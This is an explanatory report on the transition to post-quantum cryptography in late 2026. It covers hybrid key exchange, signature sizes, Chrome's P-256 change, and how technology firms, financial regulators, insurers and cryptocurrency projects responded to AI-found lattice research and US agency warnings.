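Ryan's advice to "do nothing" was for people who already use the new standards, while the NSA's advice to "immediately accelerate" was for people who still have old methods to replace. The two mostly concern different systems, so a company with ML-KEM on its website and RSA in its internal network can follow both.

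Ryan also wrote before the NSA's warning, so his advice reflects only the lattice papers, but his point about mistakes still applies. NIST asked for "both urgency and care", and the NCSC wants most users to take a measured approach. Valsorda wants the transition to come before all other cryptographic work, but accepts that software flaws that let an attacker run programs on a machine may matter more than any of it.

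The remaining difference comes from how long secrets must last. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but most people don't. He isn't worried, for example, about someone reading his Amazon purchase history in 75 years. By Mosca's test, a 75-year secret sent today is at risk from any quantum computer built before 2101, while a password that expires next month is at risk only if one appears within weeks.

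An organisation can therefore decide which data to protect first by asking how long each kind must stay secret and who might want to record it. Medical records, trade secrets and diplomatic messages come early. Public web pages come last, though they still need trustworthy signatures.

### An example: X25519 with ML-KEM-768

When a browser connects to a web service using the most common hybrid, X25519 with ML-KEM-768, it sends two public keys, 32 bytes for X25519 and 1,184 for ML-KEM. The server replies with its own 32-byte X25519 key and a 1,088-byte ML-KEM ciphertext.

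Each method gives the browser and the server a shared 32-byte secret. The browser and the server each join the two secrets into a 64-byte string and pass it through a hash-based function, which produces the keys that encrypt the traffic. An attacker who learns only one secret still faces 2^256 possibilities for the other, so must break both methods.

| What the attacker has | X25519 | ML-KEM-768 | Can the attacker read the traffic? |
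|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers and published attacks | holds | holds | no |
| A new attack on elliptic curves only | broken | holds | no |
| A flaw in ML-KEM or its software, but no quantum computer | holds | broken | no |
| A large quantum computer and today's algorithms, including Anthropic's | broken | holds | no |
| A large quantum computer and a far better lattice attack | broken | broken | yes |

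In the fourth row, ML-KEM-768 alone protects the traffic.

The operator could follow CIRG's advice on security levels and move to ML-KEM-1024. The usual TLS hybrid for that version replaces X25519 with the larger curve P-384, whose public keys take 97 bytes.

| Bytes sent | X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM public key | 1,184 | 1,568 |
| ML-KEM ciphertext | 1,088 | 1,568 |
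| Two elliptic-curve keys | 64 | 194 |
| Total | 2,336 | 3,330 |

The change adds 994 bytes to each connection. A service that opens a million connections a day would handle about one gigabyte more traffic daily, which is little for a service of that size. But the ML-KEM public key alone no longer fits into one 1,500-byte internet packet, so the browser's first message always needs at least two. With ML-KEM-768, the message often needs two already because it contains other fields.

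The larger keys would make little difference to a large website, but they could be a problem for a sensor on a slow radio link, whose chip might also lack the memory for them. CIRG's phrase "can support" allows exceptions for such devices. A website can use the larger hybrid only with browsers that offer it, so an operator who switched off ML-KEM-768 too early would leave some visitors with elliptic curves alone.

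### The disagreement over hybrids

CIRG encourages hybrids in general. *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), part of the annual report on computer security by the German agency BSI, describes them as a central measure during a transition that lasts until 2035. The NSA had long advised against them for its own systems.

The case against hybrids is that two methods need more code than one, and the extra code can contain flaws. If a flaw in the X25519 part lets an attacker take control of the server, the ML-KEM part gives no protection. An organisation that adopts a hybrid will also have to migrate again later, when it removes the elliptic-curve part.

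In the example, though, X25519 accounts for only 64 of 2,336 bytes, and most servers have run it for years. It protects against an unexpected failure of a method standardised in 2024. That makes a good case for including it on a website, but the case is weaker for a military system designed to run on a single approved suite for thirty years.

The advisory of 2 December softened the NSA's position. Valsorda quotes its instruction that anyone who needs a hybrid should follow RFC 10024, the internet standard for combining ML-KEM with elliptic curves in TLS. He takes this as permission to use X25519 with ML-KEM-768, because that hybrid is the most widely available and the NSA is in a hurry. But the NSA may have meant another hybrid in the RFC, P-384 with ML-KEM-1024, because it approves both of those methods.

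A related confusion came up on NIST's public forum in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Bernstein and Mattsson, 2024). NIST had proposed dates for phasing out elliptic curves, and Bernstein asked whether those dates would also rule out elliptic curves as one half of a hybrid. He wanted NIST to end the use of elliptic curves on their own much sooner and to state clearly that hybrids could continue. A rule that banned both uses would have forced cautious users to choose between meeting the deadline and keeping elliptic curves as a backup.

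CIRG and the NSA differ more deeply over how many mathematical foundations to rely on. CIRG wants organisations to have several to choose from. The NSA's CNSA 2.0 suite uses structured lattices for all general-purpose key agreement and signatures, and hash-based schemes only for signing software. A single suite is easier to specify, buy and test, but if structured lattices were broken, national security systems would have no other approved method of key agreement.

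### Signatures and certificates

The hybrid in the example keeps the connection secret but doesn't prove that the browser has reached the right server. The server proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. A higher authority has signed that authority's own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that the browser already trusts. The server also signs part of the conversation.

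An attacker who can forge any signature in the chain can impersonate the server. The website can't prevent this just by buying a certificate signed with ML-DSA, because the attacker can forge an RSA or elliptic-curve certificate for as long as browsers accept those for the same site. Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only after browsers stop trusting every vulnerable root. Upgrading key agreement helps sooner, because a hybrid protects recorded traffic from the first connection on which both ends support it.

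Size is a further obstacle. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and an ML-DSA-44 public key takes 1,312 bytes. If opening a web page involves five signatures and two public keys, they take about 14,700 bytes with ML-DSA-44, more than six times as much as the whole hybrid key agreement.

Organisations can move faster inside their own networks, where they control both the servers and the machines that check the certificates. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA there, with RSA-3072 or P-384 where ML-DSA isn't yet possible, and RSA-2048 as a last resort. The NSA also names RSA-3072 and P-384 as stopgaps for root certificates, and tolerates RSA-2048 for some old equipment. Shor's algorithm would break all three of these alternatives to ML-DSA, so they are only temporary. Valsorda suggests updating to OpenSSH 10.6 for logging in to remote servers,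 because it supports keys that combine ML-DSA-44 with an elliptic-curve signature.

Devices that check software updates with a public key fixed in the chip are the hardest case, because the owner can't replace the key without replacing the device. If attackers learn to forge the manufacturer's signature, they can install their own software. Buyers of long-lived equipment therefore need to consider now which signature scheme it uses.

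### Alternatives without lattices

ML-KEM is NIST's only finished post-quantum standard for key agreement. FrodoKEM avoids the structure that the new algorithm uses, but it is still a lattice scheme. The leading non-lattice candidates, HQC and Classic McEliece, use error-correcting codes.

These codes add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair bits that noise has flipped. Some codes have a fast repair method, but nobody knows one for a code that looks random, even with a quantum computer. The security of both schemes depends on that difficulty.

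HQC works much like the LWE scheme, but it uses single bits instead of larger numbers, and its errors are flipped bits. NIST selected it in March 2025 as a second method of key agreement and was still preparing the standard in May 2026 (Hay, 2026, *NIST Changed the PQC Landscape Again. What Happens When Your Algorithm Changes?*). NIST originally expected to finish in 2027.

HQC's keys are fairly small because one string of bits, shifted repeatedly, determines a whole matrix. ML-KEM uses polynomials to make the same kind of saving. HQC has different foundations and Anthropic's theorem doesn't apply to it, but a future attack might exploit its symmetry too.

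Classic McEliece is based on a scheme Robert McEliece proposed in 1978. The key's owner takes an error-correcting code whose errors can be corrected quickly and disguises it as a random code. The disguised code is the public key, and only the owner knows how to undo the disguise. Nearly fifty years of attacks have reduced the scheme's security only slightly, a better record than any lattice scheme has. Its drawback is that the public key is large.

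| Method, at security level 3 | Public key, bytes | Ciphertext, bytes | Status at NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 | standard since August 2024 |
| HQC | about 4,500 | about 9,000 | selected March 2025, standard in preparation |
| Classic McEliece | 524,160 | 156 | not selected; NIST may adopt a later international standard |

The McEliece key fills about 350 internet packets, so McEliece is a poor choice for web connections that send a new key each time. It suits a private network whose computers can store one another's keys in advance, because each new message then adds only 156 bytes.

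Either scheme could give the web service in the example two quantum-resistant parts in its key exchange. Adding HQC to X25519 and ML-KEM-768 would raise the total data exchanged from 2,336 bytes to about 15,800. An attacker with a quantum computer and a much better lattice attack would still have to break HQC. Few websites would accept the extra data today, but a bank's link between two data centres could handle it once the HQC standard is ready, because the link opens few connections and carries long-lived secrets.

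SLH-DSA (FIPS 205), which is based on hash functions, is already a finished alternative for signatures. In the simplest hash-based scheme, a signer who wants to sign one bit chooses two secret random strings and publishes their hashes. The signer later reveals the first string to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1, and anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed string and comparing the result with the published hash. To forge a signature on the other bit, an attacker would have to reverse the hash function. SLH-DSA builds a complete signature from many such one-time keys, linked by trees of hashes.

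SLH-DSA's public key can be as short as 32 bytes, but its smallest signature is 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of ML-DSA-44's, and signing is slow. Five of these signatures would add 39,280 bytes to a web page. SLH-DSA suits software updates better, because a manufacturer signs rarely and the update is much larger than the signature. In April 2026 NIST proposed further versions for keys that sign only a limited number of times, according to the publication list in its *Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

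More signature schemes may follow. Hay reports that nine entered a two-year evaluation in May 2026. HAWK, the only one based on lattices, has since dropped out, leaving eight that are not based on lattices. CIRG's request for more diverse designs is therefore closer to being met for signatures than for key agreement, where HQC is the only scheme NIST is now preparing.

### Building for replacement

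The alternatives to lattices are either not ready yet or bulky, so most organisations will rely on lattices for several years and need a way to replace them quickly. The NSA has changed such advice before. Bellovin recounts that it urged users in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves, then in 2015 told those who had not yet done so to save their money and wait for quantum-resistant methods.

Crypto-agility starts with the inventory that the NSA asks for, because an operator can't replace a method without knowing where it runs. The software must also handle keys of different sizes. A program that reserves exactly 1,184 bytes for a public key will fail when it receives a 1,568-byte ML-KEM-1024 key, and the fault may be in a supplier's product that the operator can't fix. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats this work as part of the migration, on the grounds that cryptography is now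 developing faster than people are used to.

Testing products also takes time. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026) lists NIST programmes that validate cryptographic products and inform federal purchases. A federal agency that wanted to leave ML-KEM would therefore need both a finished standard for the replacement and a validated product.

A server that accepts many encryption methods gives an attacker more chances to steer a connection towards the weakest, so operators have to remove old methods as they add new ones. Even the quickest replacement does not protect traffic that attackers have already recorded.

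## How technology companies responded and what it means for users

Cloudflare responded to the lattice papers within hours, telling its customers that post-quantum encryption was still safe. Two days later, it said it would finish its own move to post-quantum methods two years earlier than planned. The two posts are consistent because the second followed the US agencies' warning about separate weaknesses, which do not affect the new standards. Most companies that commented that week were responding to only one of the two events, and it was easy to mistake which one they meant.

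### Cloudflare

Cloudflare published the first post at about 1 a.m. UTC on 1 December (Monday evening in the United States). It told readers that their data and connections were safe because the attack needs quantum computers that don't exist. It said the attack would require billions of logical qubits or more and called the research "purely theoretical", according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a news article with advice for ordinary users. Cloudflare has a commercial interest because it sells network services that rely on ML-KEM, but CIRG reached the same conclusion about keys in use.

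On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, because AI-accelerated research had made the change more urgent. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that the company also aims to be ready to issue a new kind of website certificate by the end of March 2027. Zorz (2026) had already described this plan on 30 September in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*. By then Cloudflare had applied to four root programmes, which decide which certificate authorities browsers and operating systems trust.

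The new certificates, called Merkle tree certificates, reduce the number of large post-quantum signatures a website has to send. A certificate authority arranges many certificates in a tree of hashes, in which each higher entry is the hash of the two below it, and signs only the top. A website then sends its certificate with the few hashes that connect it to the top. In a tree of about a million certificates, that takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If the browser already has the signed top, the server needs to add only one ML-DSA-44 signature and one public key, which brings the total to 4,372 bytes, less than a third of what ordinary ML-DSA-44 certificates would take.

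Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, sounded more alarmed than either post. After his briefing on the undisclosed weaknesses, he wrote a post, quoted by Tsai, that said "Do not ignore this" and suggested calling the new standards "post-AI". He apparently wanted people to replace anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. That includes nearly all older public-key cryptography, so readers can learn little from his advice about what the AI companies found.

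### The statement by eight companies

On the evening of 2 December, hours after the agencies' warning, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a two-sentence joint statement (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). The companies "strongly support" the government's guidance to adopt NIST's post-quantum algorithms and speed up the migration "as soon as possible", and say they are working to help organisations and governments make the change across the internet.

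The statement responds to the December disclosures and doesn't mention the lattice papers. It is still relevant to those papers, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA are the main standards the companies endorsed. Anthropic signed two days after announcing that it had less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind those standards. The other signatories also had reason to be careful, since they would have to do much of the work if ML-KEM needed replacing in a few years.

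The companies set no dates and made no specific commitments. YAC News pointed out that they also did not say which of them, if any, had made the disclosures. The statement's brevity caused some alarm. Tim Hardwick of MacRumors called it "extraordinary" and noted the late hour of its release. Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*, reported that the statement left many observers wondering whether the danger had already arrived. The companies could have repeated the agencies' assurance that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

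Several signatories also stand to gain from a faster migration. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computers, and a customer who can't upgrade old machines may move to theirs.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems

When Anthropic released the lattice papers, it wrote that they "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems" (Chowdhary, *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, 2026). It advised organisations to keep migrating, use hybrids, and build systems that can switch methods quickly. Chowdhary also wrote that the lattice results had contributed to the NSA's advisory, but Anthropic and OpenAI contradicted this in their statement of 5 December.

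In the same statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. They had previously planned to finish "several years out", and now have less than seven months. Cloudflare had reported in April 2026 that Google had moved its own target up to 2029 after new estimates of how small a code-breaking quantum computer could be.

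The two companies know what the weaknesses are, and a rushed migration is expensive, so their schedule is better evidence of concern than anything they have written. It is a poor guide for other organisations, because young companies have fewer old devices to replace than Google does, and AI laboratories have unusually valuable secrets. The two companies also haven't defined what would count as finishing the migration, and the definition matters because changing key agreement on their own servers would be much easier than replacing every signature and certificate, including those of their suppliers.

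### Chrome and P-256

The change people are most likely to notice is in Chrome. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, announces that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method, with the curve P-256. Visitors to sites that depend on these keys will see a full-page warning.

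Chrome's HTTPS warning depends on the key of the authority that signed the certificate, or of any authority above it in the chain. A site can therefore trigger the warning even if its certificate is still in date (GeekRadar, *Chrome’s March HTTPS warning is about who signed the certificate*, 2026). In the table, "the authority's key" means any authority key in the chain that Chrome checks.

| Authority's key | Website's own key | What Chrome will do |
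|---|---|---|
| P-384 | P-256 | open the site normally |
| RSA | P-256 | open the site normally |
| P-256 | P-256 | show a full-page warning |
| P-256 | RSA | show a full-page warning |

An attacker who could forge signatures with a certificate authority's key could make certificates for almost any site, while forging with one website's key would let them impersonate only that site. That is a good reason to deal with the authorities first. Google also strongly encourages operators to stop using P-256 for their own servers' keys and to turn on the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768.

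Site owners had 102 days from the announcement. Many sites renew their certificates automatically every few weeks or months, but a renewed certificate helps only if the authority signs it with a different kind of key. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) notes that Google's certificate authority now discourages certificates under one root, GTS Root R4, and recommends RSA certificates under another, GTS R1. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, says its elliptic-curve authorities already use 384-bit keys, so its customers' sites should not trigger the warning.

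Google's announcement is part of the December disclosures. In it, Google links to the NSA's advisory and recommends authorities that meet CNSA 1.0, the agency's older list of approved methods. The suggested replacements, such as RSA and P-384, would not withstand a quantum computer. Google gives no technical reason for singling out P-256, and nobody with access to the undisclosed findings has publicly confirmed that they affect P-256.

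Chrome is relying on Merkle tree certificates for signatures that resist quantum computers. Google expects certificate authorities to offer them very early in 2027, and most other major browsers have announced support.

### Smaller companies and security vendors

Several security companies played down the danger, though they had a commercial reason to emphasize it. The security consultancy Latacora repeated its 2024 advice to turn on post-quantum key exchange as soon as software supports it. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) calls the lattice paper an impressive academic result and no reason to delay. It also repeats an unconfirmed guess about which older methods the disclosures concern.

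The security company runZero sells software that finds the devices on a network and produces a list close to the inventory the NSA wants operators to make. But its blog post *Cryptography whiplash* (todb, 2026) begins by assuring readers that internet encryption as a whole isn't broken.

dig (2026), in *iroh, the NSA and PQC*, took the two events separately. Iroh is software for direct encrypted connections between devices, and its makers also sell hosting for it. The post describes the lattice attack as far too expensive to run against the standards and the NSA's statement as "quite measured". It then sets out a plan for post-quantum connections and identities. The identities will be harder to change, because iroh identifies each device by its public key, and post-quantum signature keys are much longer.

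Tailscale, which sells software for private networks, added post-quantum key exchange in version 1.106 to protect against "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. The company quoted the agencies' warning, but work on the change probably began before December, because a change like this takes more than a few days to build.

| Company | Date | Response | What it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 November | Keep migrating, with hybrids | Lattice papers |
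| Cloudflare | 1 December | Post-quantum encryption is still safe | Lattice papers |
| Eight companies | 2 December | Support for a faster migration | December disclosures |
| Latacora | 2 December | Turn on post-quantum key exchange | Both |
| Cloudflare | 3 December | Own deadline moved from 2029 to 2027 | Mainly the December disclosures |
| Google | 3 December | Chrome to distrust P-256 authorities | December disclosures |
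| iroh | 3 December | Plan for post-quantum connections and identities | Both |
| runZero | 3 December | Internet encryption as a whole isn't broken | December disclosures |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December | Own systems to migrate by mid-2027 | December disclosures |

### Public reaction

Nobody seems to have published a survey of the public's reaction by 7 December, and the documented reaction is mostly discussion. CNBC reported the lattice papers and the NSA's warning together and used the word "crack", and rumours spread that no encryption was safe, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*. Tsai links to discussions of the advisory on Hacker News, Slashdot and a forum for Mac users, so interest extended beyond specialists. These threads can't show how many people changed their behaviour.

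Cloudflare's adoption figures can't show it either. They have risen steadily for more than a year, mainly because software makers turned on post-quantum encryption for everyone.

### What an ordinary user should do

In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (2026), Jacob Hoffman-Andrews and Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the news a big deal but "not the end of the world". They advised users to keep their software up to date. That is enough for most people, because current browsers already use hybrid key agreement by default.

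| Browser | First version with the hybrid by default | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox (desktop) | 132 | October 2024 |
| Chrome | 131 | November 2024 |
| Edge | 131 | November 2024 |
| Safari | 26 | September 2025 |
| Tor Browser | 15.0 | October 2025 |

The browser offers the hybrid in its first message to a website. If the server supports it, the connection uses it. Otherwise, the connection uses an older method such as X25519 alone. The page looks the same either way, though Chrome's developer tools show which method the connection used.

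On the public evidence, no one can use the lattice papers or the December disclosures to read what an up-to-date browser sends over a hybrid connection, because neither offers a practical way to break the ML-KEM half.

By early December 2026, 73% of human traffic to Cloudflare's network had this protection, GeekRadar reports, up from over 65% in April. Cloudflare's servers support the hybrid, so much of the remaining 27% probably comes from old browsers and apps. Users can fix that by updating them, if their devices allow it. For example, Safari 26 came to iPhones with iOS 26, which doesn't run on models older than the iPhone 11.

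The latest versions of Signal support a protocol that combines X25519 with a post-quantum method. Apple gave iMessage a post-quantum protocol, PQ3, in 2024. Users don't have to buy anything or change a setting in either app. A VPN advertised as quantum-safe may protect the link to its provider, but it can't upgrade a website's own encryption.

Updates can't protect messages already recorded, and they don't yet make website certificates post-quantum. If Chrome shows a full-page warning after 15 March, clicking past it is risky. Often the site's owner will have missed the deadline, but a visitor can't easily tell that site from an impostor's.

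People who use Tor to hide which sites they visit have another reason for caution. Tor sends traffic through a chain of volunteers' servers, called relays, inside several layers of encryption. In June 2026, about 45% of relays supported the hybrid for the outermost layer. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* infers that the inner layers, which provide the anonymity, still used older key exchange then. An attacker who recorded the traffic and later broke the older layers might learn who had visited which site, though the contents of a visit could stay secret if the website supports the hybrid.

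## How banks, insurers and cryptocurrency markets responded

A browser can start using post-quantum encryption after one update, but a bank has to change thousands of systems, and many of them work only if suppliers and other banks change too. Financial supervisors were already pressing banks to start switching before Anthropic published the lattice papers. They pressed harder in the first days of December but announced no new deadlines. Insurance trade journalists asked what existing policies would cover, but no insurer seems to have published new wording in response by 7 December.

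### Why finance is exposed

Banks hold records that stay sensitive for decades. A mortgage application lists a person's income, debts and address, and the loan may run for 30 years. If an attacker copies the application as it is sent over an older connection, they could use a large quantum computer to decrypt it before the borrower has repaid the loan.

Payments face a different risk, which is forgery. If an attacker could forge the signature on a payment instruction, the receiving bank would have no obvious reason to refuse it. Banks have until forgery becomes possible to replace their signatures, but they need much of that time because both ends of a payment must support the new method. If a bank switched to ML-DSA before its clearing house could check ML-DSA signatures, its payments would fail. A bank also cannot drop the old method while cash machines or card terminals still depend on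 it.

Many institutions also use the same suppliers. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) points out that one infrastructure provider's ability to upgrade can affect several financial businesses at once.

John Buselli, who works on quantum safety at IBM Research, told an insurance conference in late October that he didn't expect quantum computing to cause a catastrophe for insurers. If one came, he expected it to hit payment networks rather than a single company (Hinton, 2026, *IBM's Quantum Safety Lead Doesn't Expect A Cyber Catastrophe*, in the trade publication Cyber Insurance News). IBM builds quantum computers and sells protection against them, so it gains from interest in the subject, though it doesn't obviously gain from playing down a catastrophe.

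### Central banks and supervisors

Several of the warnings around the release were unrelated to it. On 19 November the global securities regulator urged the financial sector to take "immediate action" on quantum computing (Seers and Lang, 2026, *Global Securities Watchdog Urges Immediate Action on Quantum Risks to Finance*, Reuters). Early on 30 November, hours before the papers came out, Clancy (2026, *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*) reported that at an industry roundtable the Bank of England had stressed the need for speed.

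The clearest response to the lattice papers came the next day from Katharine Braddick, who runs the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. She told Parliament's Treasury Committee that regulators were concerned about recent cryptographic research and that firms needed contingency plans for weaknesses in their cryptography. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) connects her remarks with Anthropic's four papers. On the day she testified, the NCSC concluded that the papers posed no practical threat to the standards.

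Those positions are compatible. A migration plan sets out which systems a bank will move to ML-KEM and by when, while a contingency plan covers what the bank would do if ML-KEM, or the older method it still uses, failed earlier than expected. The lattice papers give a bank no reason to abandon its migration, but they are a fair reason to ask whether it could change methods a second time.

On Wednesday 2 December the Bank of England held the first meeting of its Systemic Resilience Council, which brings together regulators and senior industry figures. Two people briefed on the discussion told Reuters that the Bank had urged lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as quickly as possible. The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) contrasts this with earlier timelines that gave banks years to adapt. The US agencies issued their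 warning about separate weaknesses the same day, but published accounts of the meeting don't attribute the Bank's urgency to that warning or to the disclosure of Claude's attack. The Bank had set out its plans for the council before both disclosures, in its November *Financial Stability Report*.

No official timetable changed. The NCSC still wants organisations to finish their planning by 2028, upgrade priority systems by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had already said that the institutions most important to the financial system should move faster. Large British banks therefore face pressure from their supervisor's expectations, but no new legal deadline.

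Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, reported on 3 December that most of the 60 Swiss financial institutions it surveyed knew about the risk, but many had no concrete strategy. This may explain why supervisors are impatient. Insurance Journal's *Swiss Financial Regulator Urges Action on Quantum-Safe Encryption* (2026) reports the findings as part of a general warning about cyber risks and doesn't link them to Anthropic's work.

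That day Martin Moloney, deputy head of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for financial regulation, told a banking conference that regulators had no clear route to the tools they needed. White (2026) quotes him in *Global Finance Watchdogs Struggle to Mitigate Growing Cyber Risks, Official Warns* as saying it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to". Bank regulators' usual remedy is to make banks hold more capital, which absorbs losses, but Moloney doubted that it was the right one here. Capital can repay the victims of a forged payment, but it can't prevent the next one or restore a payment system.

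He also said that governments treat these risks as matters of national security and may disagree about what to do. The December weaknesses are an example. The NSA and the AI companies know which cryptography they affect, but an international body that advises banks in many countries may have to rely on the public statements.

| Date | Source of the warning | Message | Link to the disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
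| 19 November | Global securities regulator | Act immediately on quantum risks | Earlier than both |
| 30 November, morning | Bank of England | Move quickly | Earlier than both |
| 1 December | Prudential Regulation Authority | Make contingency plans | Followed the lattice papers |
| 2 December | Bank of England | Adopt post-quantum methods as fast as possible | No single cause reported |
| 3 December | FINMA | Many firms lack concrete plans | None reported |
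| 3 December | FSB official | Regulators lack a clear way forward | General remarks, a day after the US warning |

### One failure, many claims

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. An insurer might have 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, and in nearly every year the number will fall between 70 and 130. Annual premiums of $130 million would almost always cover the cost.

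The claims could instead all come from one flaw in an encryption method that every customer uses. If that flaw has a 1% chance of appearing in any year, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion, or about 77 years of premiums, in a year when the flaw appears. Signing up more customers, which makes independent claims more predictable, only makes this shared loss larger. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, have the same problem because their clients' customers use the same encryption.

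These invented figures exaggerate the danger in one respect, since attackers would have to exploit the flaw against one target after another and many customers would escape. They also make the pricing look too easy, because insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes but have no comparable record of widely used encryption failing. Buselli said nobody had shown him how to price quantum risk.

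Insurers already worry about other failures that could affect many customers at once. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw*, an article about Anthropic's use of AI to find software flaws, suggests that actuaries reconsider how often they expect attacks. It emphasizes suppliers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which have contributed to recent near misses. An insurer can ask its customers which cloud company they use and limit how many of them depend on the same one. It can't spread encryption risk this way because most browsers and large websites use the same hybrid key exchange, X25519 with ML-KEM-768.

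The lattice papers hardly affect the chance of a claim in 2027, because nobody can carry out an attack that needs more than 2^1000 operations. They matter more to insurers in the longer term. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on the same mathematical problem, so once companies have moved to both and stopped using elliptic curves, one very good attack could expose their secrets and let an impostor forge their signatures. CIRG asked standards bodies for more varied designs for security reasons. Variety would also help insurers, because a single discovery would then affect fewer of their customers.

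Trade press coverage was uneven. On 30 November, Owens (2026) told insurance professionals in *Anthropic reportedly breaks heavy duty encryption standard* that Anthropic had reportedly found a way to crack ML-KEM. The papers contain no such attack on keys in use. Four days later, Hines (2026) correctly called the flaws theoretical in *AI finds theoretical flaws in the encryption standard*, but opened with the eight technology companies urging clients to "upgrade again". Those companies were responding to the December disclosures, and they recommended the same standards that were described as flawed in the headline.

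Some insurers were already capping cover for losses from AI and from "LLM-jacking", the theft of access to language models, before the lattice papers appeared, according to Daniel Winn, a broker at Jensten, in the trade magazine Insurance Business' *How Anthropic's Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears*. He was discussing unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model, not cryptography, so the caps are not evidence that insurers reacted to the papers.

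### Stolen data and one-year policies

Hines wants brokers to ask at renewal whether a policy covers "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. It may not, because many cyber policies pay only for incidents that a customer discovers and reports while the policy is in force, and some exclude anything that began before a set date. If a thief records a company's traffic in 2027 and reads it in 2037, the 2027 policy will have expired without a claim, and the 2037 policy may exclude the theft because it happened ten years earlier.

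Black Kite, a company that rates other firms' security from the outside, said in early November that insurers had already asked it about readiness for quantum computers. About 68,600 of the 330,000 companies it monitors, or 21%, had at least one public system that supported hybrid key exchange. But Hinton (2026), in *One In Five Companies Look Quantum-Ready From Outside*, reports that Black Kite's research chief credited much of this to the companies' cloud providers. An underwriter who relied on the rating might therefore give a company credit for a setting its supplier had switched on, and learn nothing about the company's internal network.

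Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing keys and certificates, found less adoption in a smaller survey of 30 senior security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. None was deploying post-quantum cryptography, and two were testing it. With only 30 answers, the true share of such organisations deploying it could be as high as about one in ten. The surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a company can use a hybrid through its cloud provider without its security team having deployed anything.

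*Stolen Encrypted Data Could Be Read Years Later* (Hinton, 2026), an article prompted by the NSA's advisory, reports that Keyfactor's security chief, Chris Hickman, wants breach laws to change. American state laws generally don't require a company to notify anyone when a thief takes encrypted, and therefore unreadable, files. Hickman thinks the people affected should be told at the time of the theft. Notifying them then would settle part of the problem with dates, because the insurance policy in force at that time could pay for the notices.

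The proposal is too broad if it covers every stolen encrypted file. Companies usually encrypt stored files with AES, which needs no post-quantum replacement. If the thief didn't get the AES key, a quantum computer would be little help. The danger is greater when the thief also has a copy of that key protected by RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, or has recorded a connection that used either one to establish its keys. A law limited to those cases would produce fewer notices, and people would have more reason to read them.

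### Coins and lattice signatures

Owning a cryptocurrency means holding the private key that signs payments. Most coins use elliptic-curve signatures. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the secp256k1 curve, while Cardano and Solana use a different one. Anthropic's lattice algorithm doesn't apply to any of these signatures, and the RSA rumour wasn't about them either.

Shor's algorithm applies to Bitcoin's signatures, though the cat-qubit design published in October would need about an hour to break each key. Bitcoin adds a new block of payments about every ten minutes, so that machine would usually be too slow to redirect a payment in progress. But many owners' public keys are already visible on the ledger, often because they have paid from the same address before. An attacker could take as long as needed to break those keys and then spend any coins left at the addresses.

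The lattice papers therefore matter to projects that plan to replace their signatures. Every payment carries a signature and usually a public key. The network's computers check this data and many store it permanently, so developers care a great deal about its size.

| Signature method | Signature and public key, bytes | Would Shor's algorithm break it? | Does it rest on structured lattices? |
|---|---|---|---|
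| Elliptic curve (secp256k1) | 97 | yes | no |
| FN-DSA-512 | 1,563 | no | yes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 3,732 | no | yes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | 7,888 | no | no |

FN-DSA is attractive because it is the most compact of the three replacements. In 2022 the cryptocurrency Algorand began using Falcon, the scheme behind FN-DSA, to certify the state of its ledger. The new algorithm doesn't break FN-DSA, but FN-DSA's higher security level comes from a larger degree, which matters to any project that expects to rely on it for decades.

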